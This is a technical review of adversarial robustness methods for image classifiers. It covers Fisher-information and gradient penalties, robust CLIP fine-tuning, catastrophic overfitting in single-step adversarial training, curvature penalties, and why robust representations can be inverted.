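Earlier gradient penalties had done much worse on large datasets, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the difference to the activation function. They took a ResNet-50, replaced its rectified linear units (ReLUs) with a smooth alternative, either GeLU or SiLU, and briefly retrained it to recover its accuracy. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with the gradient penalty or with adversarial training, and attacked it with AutoAttack at 4/255.

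| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the penalty but by only one point under adversarial training. The ReLU network can therefore be robust when trained adversarially, so the problem lies in training it with this penalty. The ReLU network's gradient with respect to the image jumps at the borders between linear regions. Gradient descent cannot account for these jumps, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that it is not guaranteed to reduce the penalty. Even the smooth networks needed an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate.

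Finlay and Oberman's networks also used ReLUs but trained without collapsing. This may be because their finite difference compares the loss at two points, and so includes the effect of any border between them. The two studies also differ in their data, networks and penalty weights, and neither used the other's method of calculation.

### Gradients concentrated on edges

Robust networks also differ from standard ones in where their gradients are large. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the size of the loss gradient at each pixel with the strength of the image's edges there. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was −0.44 for the standard Swin transformer and +0.57 for both robust ones. The standard network is most sensitive to changes in flat regions, such as a clear sky, while the robust networks are most sensitive to changes along outlines.

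To test whether this pattern contributes to robustness, they trained a network to have it. They added a loss term that increases the cosine similarity between the gradient of a class's logit and a map of the image's edges. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so this term does not constrain the gradient's size. The network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about three-fifths of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved.

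The structure of a network's sensitivity therefore matters, not only a single measure of its size. Size may still matter, since the gradient may have shrunk as a side effect, and the paper's main results do not include the gradient's norm for this network.

The structure of a gradient can also affect how much an L∞ attack raises the loss. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 values. If a gradient with an L2 norm of 1 is spread evenly over all of them, its L1 norm is 388. If it is spread evenly over only 1% of them, its L1 norm is 39, so an L∞ attack can raise the loss only a tenth as much to first order. The squared L2 norm, which determines the trace of the Fisher matrix, is the same in both cases. Concentrating gradients on edges could therefore protect a network against L∞ attacks in a way that the trace does not measure.

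### Training along the Fisher eigenvector

Wei and colleagues use the Fisher matrix to choose the training perturbation instead of adding a penalty. In November 2026 they reported results for networks trained on equal numbers of clean images and images altered by one step along the matrix's leading eigenvector, with ordinary cross-entropy loss on both. Although the method takes only one step, computing it requires about as many gradients as ten-step PGD for a CIFAR-10 image, and 200 gradients for an image from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

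They compared this method with PGD training, TRADES and a second method of their own, which takes several steps to increase the sum of the cross-entropy loss and the KL divergence. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5.

| Training | Clean | Robust | Median λ_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.87% | 62.37% | 0.144 |
| TRADES | 80.72% | 64.93% | 0.301 |
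| Combined loss | 81.90% | 70.15% | 0.113 |
| Fisher eigenvector | 82.69% | 70.47% | 0.029 |

The eigenvector method has the lowest median eigenvalue and the highest robust accuracy, as the theory predicts. The rest of the table fits the theory less well. TRADES is more robust than PGD training although its median eigenvalue is twice as large. The eigenvector method's median eigenvalue is a quarter of the combined loss's, but its robust accuracy is only 0.3 points higher, and under a ten-step Carlini–Wagner attack its accuracy is five points lower (55.25% against 60.33%).

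The median λ_max may be the wrong summary. At a budget of 0.5, the quadratic formula gives a worst-case divergence of 0.125 λ_max, which is 0.038 for the median image under TRADES and 0.004 under the eigenvector method. Moving a two-class prediction from 0.881 to 0.5 takes a divergence of 0.33, so neither image is likely to be misclassified. The eigenvalues that matter most are those of the images AutoAttack fooled, which made up only 14% to 21% of the images these networks had classified correctly.

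The difference in eigenvalues may also come partly from confidence, which lowers F(x) even if the logits stay just as steep. Cross-entropy training on attacked images pushes a network towards confident answers, while the KL term in TRADES only penalises changes in its answers. Comparing the Jacobians would help to separate the effect of confidence from that of flatter logits, but Wei and colleagues report only the eigenvalues.

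The training and test perturbations also differ. The training step changes every pixel value by 8/255, so its L2 norm is more than three times the L2 test budget. The results therefore do not measure the networks' robustness to an L∞ attack at 8/255, where other forms of single-step training can collapse.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-18 reached 23.20% robust accuracy with the eigenvector method and 24.30% with the combined loss. The eigenvector algorithm sums over every class exactly, so sampling noise cannot explain the gap, although Wei and colleagues suggest that 200 classes make the estimate of the Fisher matrix noisier. With more classes, F(x) can have more large eigenvalues, so a single eigenvector may describe less of the network's sensitivity. Wei and colleagues also suggest that one step is less reliable than several when a network fits its data poorly, which is plausible here.

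### Penalising the movement of a hidden layer

All these methods act on the predictions, so they can leave a hidden layer sensitive in directions that the head ignores. A penalty on the layer itself covers those directions too. Under the Gaussian noise model, the KL divergence between the clean and altered representations is ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖²/2σ². Adding β times the worst-case squared shift of the features to the loss is therefore the same as adding 2σ²β times the worst-case divergence. Under a small L2 budget, this is approximately

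β · max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖² ≈ σ²βε² λ_max(F_z(x)).

The noise variance cancels on the right-hand side because F_z is proportional to 1/σ². Under this noise model, penalising the worst-case shift means penalising the Fisher information of the representation. If this penalty is used on its own, however, the network can reduce it trivially by shrinking all its features and enlarging the head to compensate.

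One way to rule this out is to add real noise. In *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2019), the network produces a mean and a variance for each feature, and the head receives a random sample. Shrinking the means therefore makes the signal weaker relative to the noise. The training loss includes β times the trace of F_z, averaged over the images.

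A step of length ε in any direction changes the representation by at most (ε²/2) tr F_z. Pensia and colleagues state that the change equals this bound in every direction, and that their penalty is therefore the same as the objective of adversarial training. Because the trace is only an upper bound, their penalty also suppresses harmless sensitivity.

Their simplest example shows how the penalty changes what a classifier relies on. Two equally common classes are centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and both have a variance of 2 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second. The best linear classifier depends almost entirely on the second coordinate. Its accuracy is 99%, but an L2 attack of length 1.1 reduces it to about 50%.

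For a single feature wᵀx with noise of variance 1, the trace of F_z is ‖w‖². A strong penalty makes w so small that the added noise matters more than the variance of the data, and the best feature then weights the two coordinates equally. Without the added noise, a classifier in that direction is right 91% of the time on clean data and 62% under attack. An even stronger penalty makes the signal so small relative to the noise that accuracy falls towards 50% even on clean data.

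On MNIST, a single-layer network trained without the penalty had 14.31% accuracy under a fast gradient sign method attack with an L∞ budget of 0.1. As β increased, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy fell. Pensia and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a deeper network, though this one-step attack is a weak test of that network. They did not compare either network with adversarial training. *ITSA* (2022) later used a version of the penalty that takes less computation, so that networks estimating depth from pairs of images would not rely on shortcuts in their training data.

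### Worst-case mutual information

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, object that Fisher information captures only average sensitivity to very small changes. The word "average" applies to the trace that Pensia and colleagues used but not to the largest eigenvalue. The restriction to small changes applies to both. Their alternative is to train an encoder without labels on the objective

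maximise over h: min over X′ of I(X′; h(X′)),

where I is mutual information and X′ is the set of training images after an attacker has altered each one by at most ε. Nothing here directly penalises movement of the features. The encoder has to keep information about its input even when the attacker chooses that input to destroy as much information as possible.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on what any head can achieve. If K classes are equally common and I_min is the minimum in the objective above, robust accuracy is at most

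(I_min + log 2) / log K.

The highest estimate of I_min among their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks was 1.08, which gives a ceiling of 77.0%. Their robust networks had measured accuracies of around 50%.

These figures depend heavily on the estimator, because the true mutual information of a deterministic layer is normally infinite, and the ceiling would then restrict nothing. Zhu and colleagues get finite values because they train a second network to estimate mutual information from a limited sample. The comparison between networks is still interesting, because the estimates on clean images were higher for adversarially trained networks (up to 1.75) than for standard ones (up to 1.25), which is hard to reconcile with a simple loss of information about the input.

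The objective worked moderately well as a training method. Zhu and colleagues trained an encoder with 64 features on CIFAR-10, added a two-layer head and attacked the whole network with PGD, using perturbations of up to 8/255 in L∞ norm. With a head trained on clean images, robust accuracy was 14.1%, compared with 0.2% for an encoder trained to maximise ordinary mutual information. With an adversarially trained head, the two encoders reached 31.5% and 15.1% respectively. Training the entire network adversarially with labels gave 40.5%.

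The head trained on clean images was more robust earlier in its training, when its accuracy under attack peaked at 27.5%. Further training raised its clean accuracy from 51.6% to 62.5% but halved its accuracy under attack. The encoder stayed fixed throughout, so a robust representation was not enough to make the head robust.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

The largest tests of a representation penalty use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors, called embeddings, that lie close together when an image and a text match. CLIP classifies an image by comparing the image's embedding with those of captions such as "A photo of a dog" and choosing the caption with the highest cosine similarity. This is called zero-shot classification because it works without training on the classes in question.

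Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned the image encoder with a method they call FARE. Its loss for an image x is

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖²,

where h is the encoder in training and h₀ is a frozen copy of the original. If this loss equals L, both h(x) and h(x + δ) lie within √L of h₀(x), so an attack can move the embedding by at most 2√L. The frozen target also removes the rescaling problem, because an encoder that shrank its embeddings would move away from the target.

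They compared FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method that applies ordinary adversarial training to CLIP's predictions for the ImageNet classes. Both methods used the same encoder, the same images, ten PGD steps and an L∞ budget of 4/255, so the main difference is whether the loss acts on the representation or on the output. Two epochs of fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on 13 other datasets, under the first two attacks in AutoAttack.

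| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0% | 73.1% | 0% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

On ImageNet, whose labels TeCoA used in training, TeCoA's output loss gives 11 points more robust accuracy than FARE. On the other datasets, the two methods are about equally robust at 4/255, and FARE preserves more clean accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues measured an adversarial embedding loss of 903.8 for the original encoder, 335.0 for TeCoA and 81.9 for FARE. The fourfold difference between TeCoA and FARE corresponds to almost no difference in average robust accuracy at 4/255. This loss is a squared distance that counts every direction equally, whereas a classifier's decision depends on a few directions and on the margin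 between the classes.

The other directions matter when a different system uses the embedding. LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images, receives CLIP's full embedding. TeCoA's loss depends only on cosine similarity, so it doesn't constrain the embedding's length. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with those trained by FARE and TeCoA, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On clean images, LLaVA's average score across four captioning and question-answering tasks was 76.2 with the original encoder, 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, it was 1.0 with the original encoder, 26.3 with FARE and 24.0 with TeCoA.

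An attack with 10,000 iterations made LLaVA produce a chosen sentence in every trial with the original encoder, but in none with either robust encoder. TeCoA's loss used only ImageNet captions, yet it also protected LLaVA, which uses the embedding quite differently. An output penalty can thus make a representation more stable well beyond the directions its own head uses.

With FARE, early training at large budgets can push the embeddings of clean images away from their original positions. *LORE* (2025) explicitly constrains them to stay close to those positions, and its average clean accuracy in zero-shot classification improved by 0.5 points at the smallest training budget and 5.5 at the largest. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one encoder with the cross-entropy loss and another with the embedding distance, then combines their weights.

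On the output side, *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that attacks against a simple caption may fail when a richer description replaces it, and that encoders fine-tuned on these simple-caption attacks are less robust. This is a practical example of a loss that covers too few directions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses web images with their own captions instead of a fixed list of classes. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 33.62% over 14 datasets, though at an L∞ budget of only 1/255.

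The choice of images also matters for the embedding loss. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet and found that the robustness carried over to other tasks. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applied the same loss to encoders for models that predict how an environment will change, and found that the loss needed images from the task itself. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) keeps FARE's frozen target but adds a loss on the ranking of candidate matches, because recognising a place depends on which stored image ranks first.

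Short fine-tuning also has limits. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), FARE scored about 41 under attack at 4/255, while three encoders from large-scale adversarial training scored between 51 and 58. These encoders differ from FARE in size and training data as well as loss, so the gap cannot be attributed to the embedding penalty alone.

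## Where the small-perturbation approximation fails

The quadratic formula ½ δᵀF(x)δ holds when the perturbation δ is small enough that the Jacobian and the predicted probabilities change little between x and x + δ. The usual budgets may not be that small, since an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of up to about 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. When the length increases from 0.1 to 1.74, the quadratic term grows about 300-fold, while a cubic term, which the formula omits, grows about 5,300-fold.

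### The third-order remainder

With its error term included, the expansion is

KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + δ) ) = ½ δᵀF(x)δ + R₃(δ).

Zhang and colleagues give a bound on the remainder, R₃(δ). If no third derivative of the divergence exceeds M in absolute value, then

|R₃(δ)| ≤ (M/6) ‖δ‖₁³ ≤ (M/6) n^(3/2) ‖δ‖₂³,

where ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and n is the number of pixel values. At 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, ‖δ‖₁ can reach 96, which makes the bound about 149,000M. It is informative only if M is around one in a million or less.

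A ReLU network has no finite M, because its Jacobian jumps at the borders between linear regions, where the derivatives in the bound do not exist. The derivatives at x also contain no information about the next region. Suppose an image has one pixel and the logit is k · max(0, x − 0.01). At x = 0, the Fisher information and all the higher derivatives are zero. Yet moving to x = 0.03 causes a divergence of 0.43 if k is 100 and 9.3 if k is 1,000.

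*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives global bounds on a related quantity, the rate at which the Jacobian changes. If no layer increases the distance between inputs, the network's bound is the sum of the layers' bounds. This works for smooth layers, but a ReLU layer has no finite bound because its derivative jumps. These jumps may also have hampered Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' gradient penalty.

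Zhang and colleagues also measured the remainder. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it was 0.00068 for alterations of up to 8/255. They compare this with a mean λ_max of 0.77 and conclude that it is negligible. But the remainder is a divergence, and an eigenvalue must be multiplied by half the squared length of the alteration before the two can be compared. If the alterations were random corners of the permitted box, the average quadratic term (ε²/2) tr F would lie between 0.0004 and 0.0034, so the remainder could be anywhere from a fifth of the quadratic term to nearly twice as large.

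### Low Fisher information without robustness

The approximation can fail badly even when the logits are perfectly linear. The earlier logistic classifier had a weight norm of 4 and a logit of 2. Multiplying all its weights by four changes neither the decision boundary nor the predicted class of any image.

| | Original weights | Weights × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
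| Probability of class 1 | 0.881 | 0.9997 |
| Largest eigenvalue of F | 1.68 | 0.086 |
| Approximate divergence at ε = 1 | 0.84 | 0.043 |
| Exact divergence at ε = 1 | 1.52 | 7.99 |

The eigenvalue of the Fisher information falls by 95%, but an attack still needs exactly the same perturbation to change the decision. At ε = 1, the true divergence is 186 times the value predicted by the small-perturbation approximation.

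The cubic term shows where the error comes from. If an attack moves the logit by t towards the boundary, the divergence is

½ σ(1 − σ) t² · [ 1 + (2σ − 1)t/3 + … ],

where σ is the predicted probability of class 1. The quadratic formula keeps only the 1 in the brackets, so it needs t to be well below 3 for a confident prediction. At ε = 0.1, t is 0.4 with the original weights and 1.6 with the larger ones. The formula is about 10% too low in the first case and 46% too low in the second.

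Any network with a linear head allows the same rescaling. Zhang and colleagues write that a highly confident prediction indicates "a stable and robust region", but the example contradicts this. Ordinary training also pushes networks toward larger logits, because these still reduce the cross-entropy loss after the network classifies its training images correctly. In the earlier measurements, standard networks still had more Fisher information on average than adversarially trained ones, so their steep logits must have raised it more than their confidence lowered it. For a single image classified with high confidence, a low eigenvalue is weak evidence of robustness unless the distance to the boundary is also known.

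The rescaling can also make attacks fail. In the example, it shrinks the gradient of the loss from 0.477 to 0.0054. The fast gradient sign method ignores the gradient's size, so it still works at this scale. But if the weights grow by another factor of four, the logit is 32, the probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the computed gradient is zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, although the boundary is still only 0.5 away. Researchers call this gradient masking, because adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead to them. Croce and Hein effectively reversed the rescaling when they divided a network's scores by a constant, and PGD began to work.

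An attack can also fail when gradients are large. If the loss surface is jagged, the gradient at the image doesn't point toward an adversarial example, and an attack with few steps won't find one. Single-step adversarial training can produce such a surface.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter, in *Fast is better than free*, tried to make adversarial training faster by replacing PGD with one fast-gradient-sign step. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and tested it using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

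| Training attack | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the image itself | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two networks that ended with no robustness had some earlier in training. Their accuracy under PGD rose at first and then dropped suddenly to zero, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training just before the drop preserved 38.86% robust accuracy in the first case but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points. They suspected that the training examples lacked variety, since a step that starts at the image itself always lands on a corner of the permitted box.

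Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested that explanation by training with PGD but moving every perturbation to a corner of the box. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not the reason a random start helps. They argue that it helps by shortening the perturbation, because the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. A random start reduces the typical L2 length from 1.74 to about 1.52, the length it would have if every pixel changed by 7/255. A plain step of 7/255 without randomness gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. At a budget of 10/255, the random start no longer prevented the collapse.

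Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point within the perturbation budget. If the loss is linear there, the alignment is 1. When one run collapsed around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

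The same failure occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified fine-grained noise, so a small random change switched on many of its units. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

These results give a rough limit for the small-perturbation approximation. If the loss were close to linear throughout the perturbation budget, one step would find nearly the worst perturbation, and one-step and multi-step training should produce similar networks. On CIFAR-10, the networks were similar for budgets up to about 6/255, but at 8/255 those trained with one step could collapse.

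To prevent the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty called GradAlign, equal to one minus the gradient alignment. The penalty depends on the gradient's direction but not its size. Single-step training with this penalty remained stable even at 32/255, although it took about three times as long.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Loss of linearity describes the collapse, but researchers still disagree about its cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network loses nearly all the features it had used for more than one class. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) relates the collapse to how widely the gradient spreads over the pixels, and adapts the norm of the training attack. With a noisy start and a consistency term, its method reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on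 CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. If they are right, the one-step alteration itself becomes a clue to the correct class, which would explain why one of their collapsed networks classified 76.62% of images correctly under the one-step attack and none under PGD. Fine-tuning on clean images repaired their collapsed networks only briefly.

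Pan (2026), *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, gives the most detailed measurements. Pan saved a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during single-step training, along with a running average of its weights. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this path the network lost about three-quarters of its robust accuracy, but the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, so it does almost nothing to reverse the drift.

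Pan suggests that the last layer can drift as in the weight-scaling example. Larger margins leave every clean prediction unchanged but flatten the loss, so attacks with few steps stall. Pan presents this as a sketch and does not prove that real networks follow this route. The measurements do show gradient masking, since after the collapse, accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86% while ten-step PGD defeated the network.

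As a remedy, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than eight points. Combined with penalties on the difference between clean and attacked logits, the resets achieved 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and prevented collapse in all four runs. They did not fix plain single-step training, where the running average also drifts. *SORA* (2026) groups other remedies by strategy, including random noise and adaptive step sizes, and uses second-order information in its own training attack.

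### Penalties on curvature and non-linearity

Researchers have also penalised the departure from linearity directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, proposed CURE, which fine-tunes a standard network with the loss

ℓ(x) + a ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

Here a is a weight, h is a step length, and z is a unit vector along the sign of the loss gradient, a direction in which the loss tends to curve strongly. For small h, the difference between the two gradients is h times the Hessian times z.

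CURE's finite step h is essential for a ReLU network. Inside one linear region, the Hessian of the loss is exactly F(x), as derived earlier, so CURE with an infinitesimal h would be another Fisher penalty. With a larger h, the two gradients that CURE compares can come from different regions, and the penalty then includes the jumps in the Jacobian that F(x) leaves out.

On CIFAR-10, a large WideResNet trained with CURE reached 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for adversarial training. A ResNet-18 reached 36.3% robust accuracy with CURE and 43.7% with adversarial training. Attacks with 100 steps lowered the CURE-trained WideResNet's robust accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was less effective than PGD, so gradient masking does not seem to explain the robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the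 remaining gap may come from higher-order effects or poorly tuned settings.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, do not rely on a second-order expansion at all. They measure the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere within the budget,

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x) |,

and train on

ℓ(x) + a γ(ε, x) + b |δ*ᵀ∇ℓ(x)|,

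where δ* is the alteration at which the error is largest. The two penalties together cover both ways in which an attack can raise the loss, since |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| is at most |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

This method is closer to TRADES than it looks. The gradients of the loss average to zero over labels drawn from the network's prediction, so

KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + δ) ) = Σ p(y|x) [ ℓ(x + δ, y) − ℓ(x, y) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x, y) ].

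The KL divergence exactly equals the linear approximation's error, averaged over predicted labels. Qin and colleagues instead take the absolute value of the error for the true label.

The penalty used by Qin and colleagues also constrains the Fisher term. F(x) is a sum of non-negative contributions from each class, so δᵀF(x)δ is at least p(y|x)(δᵀ∇ℓ)² for the true label y. If the quadratic model is accurate, a small γ makes the Fisher term small, which limits the gradient. Qin and colleagues proved such a bound and confirmed in experiments that penalizing γ can suffice without the third term. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way with two search steps had 44.5% robust accuracy, while adversarial training with two steps gave 0%.

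The table shows their main results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-152 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 attack tries every wrong class in turn, and the ImageNet results are for 1,000 images.

| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 85.27% | 49.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES | 88.11% | 50.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CURE | 84.45% | 45.51% |
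| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Local linearity | 86.28% | 52.81% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial, 30 steps | 69.20% | 39.70% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Local linearity, two steps | 72.70% | 47.00% |

The local-linearity network took seven hours to train on ImageNet, compared with 36 for the adversarially trained one. At a perturbation size of 16/255, however, the local-linearity network was no more robust (6.1% against 6.3%), and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

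*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) later used a similar penalty specifically to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Such penalties do not always succeed. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark results that Pan reports, GradAlign has 47.99% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. ELLE, a 2024 local-linearity penalty that needs less compute, averages 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25 points, probably because some of its runs collapsed.

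### Near-linearity after adversarial training

A defender of the Fisher account can reply, with good evidence, that adversarial training itself makes a network nearly linear within its perturbation budget. At 4/255, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' standard network had 38.0% accuracy under a one-step attack and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After adversarial fine-tuning, it had 61.0% and 56.9%, so the one-step attack found most of the adversarial examples that the 20-step attack did. Qin and colleagues measured γ at around 0.1 in networks trained with four or more PGD steps and around 10 in those trained with one or two. Roth and colleagues' measurements of hidden features also support the reply.

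This makes local sensitivity a reasonable description of a trained robust network, with two qualifications. First, the changes in the logits must be small as well as linear, as the weight-scaling example shows. Second, if the loss itself is nearly linear, any substantial rise in it comes mostly from the gradient, and the Fisher term is small by comparison. This fits the first-order account of cross-entropy training better than the Fisher account.

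The small-perturbation approximation can fail during training. Networks start out fairly linear, with a gradient alignment of about 0.85 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-18, but whether they stay that way depends on the attack used in training. In Qin and colleagues' experiments at 8/255, training with one or two PGD steps ended with 0% robust accuracy, while training with four ended with 45.9%. A penalty on F(x) at the clean images does not depend on the number of attack steps, so it does not distinguish between these procedures.

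## Why robust representations can be inverted

Images are easier to reconstruct from robust representations than from standard ones, even though adversarial training is supposed to remove information about the input. Terzi and colleagues' attempt to reconcile this result with their own claim has gaps, and a simpler explanation accounts for more of the evidence.

### Recovering an image from its features

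*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compares standard and robust ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "fish". The robust networks were trained with an L2 budget of 3. On Restricted ImageNet, the robust network classified 92.4% of clean images correctly and 81.9% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 98.0% and 4.7% for the standard network.

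To invert the representation of a target image x₂, they started from an unrelated image or random noise, x₁, and took 10,000 gradient steps to solve

minimise over δ: ‖h(x₁ + δ) − h(x₂)‖₂.

The search used only the target's features, with no model of what natural images look like. With the standard network, the result had nearly the same features as the target but often still looked like the starting image. With the robust network, the result resembled the target whichever image the search started from. This also held for target images from classes outside the training data.

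The search through the standard network found an image whose features matched the target's, but the image did not look like the target. Low sensitivity makes such matches harder to find, because if a change of length 1 in the image moves the features by at most L, moving them a distance D takes a change of at least D/L. Engstrom and colleagues confirmed this by limiting the length of δ. In the robust network, the search could not get close to the target's features until the limit was far above the training budget. The Fisher account would predict this part of the result. However, low sensitivity guarantees only that a match lies far from the starting image, not that it looks like the target.

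### Effective images

Terzi and colleagues argue that a robust network's features still contain the details of the image, but its classifier does not use them. They measure what the classifier uses with effective information, which counts only the information that survives when noise is added to the weights. Inversion uses features computed without this noise, so it can recover details that the noise would destroy.

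They illustrate this with "effective images", which are meant to show what the classifier sees. By their definition, a network with noisy weights computes the target features, and the search matches them using the original network:

minimise over x′: ‖h_{w+n}(x) − h_w(x′)‖₂.

Their algorithm instead takes the target from the original network and adds fresh noise to the weights at every step of the search. The two procedures can give different images, because a single noise sample in the target only shifts the features to be matched, while fresh noise at every step favours an image that fits many noisy networks on average.

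In another experiment, Terzi and colleagues drew the noise once and kept it fixed throughout the search. The search then converged in about 200 steps instead of about 8,000, and the reconstructions looked much better. They suggest that noise helps the search escape local minima, but fixed noise cannot push the search out of a minimum it reaches later, because it only replaces one deterministic network with a slightly different one. The improvement is also hard to reconcile with their account, since noise that destroys details should make reconstructions worse. It is better evidence about how difficult the search is than about how much information the representation contains.

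Terzi and colleagues also inverted ResNet-18 networks trained with different perturbation budgets, and an intermediate budget gave the best reconstructions. They think that networks trained with smaller budgets are too irregular for the inversion search to work well, and that larger budgets remove details. This would fit a loss of information at large budgets, but the evidence consists of example pictures.

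### The log-determinant formula

To connect effective information with the representation Fisher information, Terzi and colleagues use a formula from Achille and colleagues, who adapted it from earlier work on neurons:

I_eff ≈ H(x) − E[ ½ log( (2πe)^k / det F_z(x) ) ].

Here H(x) is the entropy of the images and k is the number of pixel values. The second term is the entropy of a Gaussian with covariance F_z⁻¹. The formula therefore treats the images compatible with a noisy representation as having a Gaussian distribution. A smaller determinant of F_z means a wider distribution and less information.

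The formula is accurate only when the measurement is much more precise than what was already known about the input. Suppose a single pixel's value is Gaussian with variance 1, and a linear measurement with Gaussian noise has Fisher information F about it. The exact mutual information is ½ log(1 + F), while the formula gives ½ log F. At F = 100, they are 2.308 and 2.303. At F = 0.01, they are 0.005 and −2.303, and the second value is impossible because mutual information cannot be negative.

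With many pixels, this condition must hold in every direction, which is impossible for most classifiers. A ResNet-18 has 512 features in its last hidden layer and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the matrix that both papers give for F_z has at least 2,560 zero eigenvalues. Its determinant is therefore zero, and the formula gives minus infinity for both robust and standard networks. For linear features and Gaussian images with covariance C, the exact expression is ½ log det(I + CF_z), where zero eigenvalues contribute nothing.

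Terzi and colleagues define F_z as an average over images, but the formula requires the matrix at each image. If different images have different insensitive directions, the average may have no zero eigenvalues even when the individual matrices have them.

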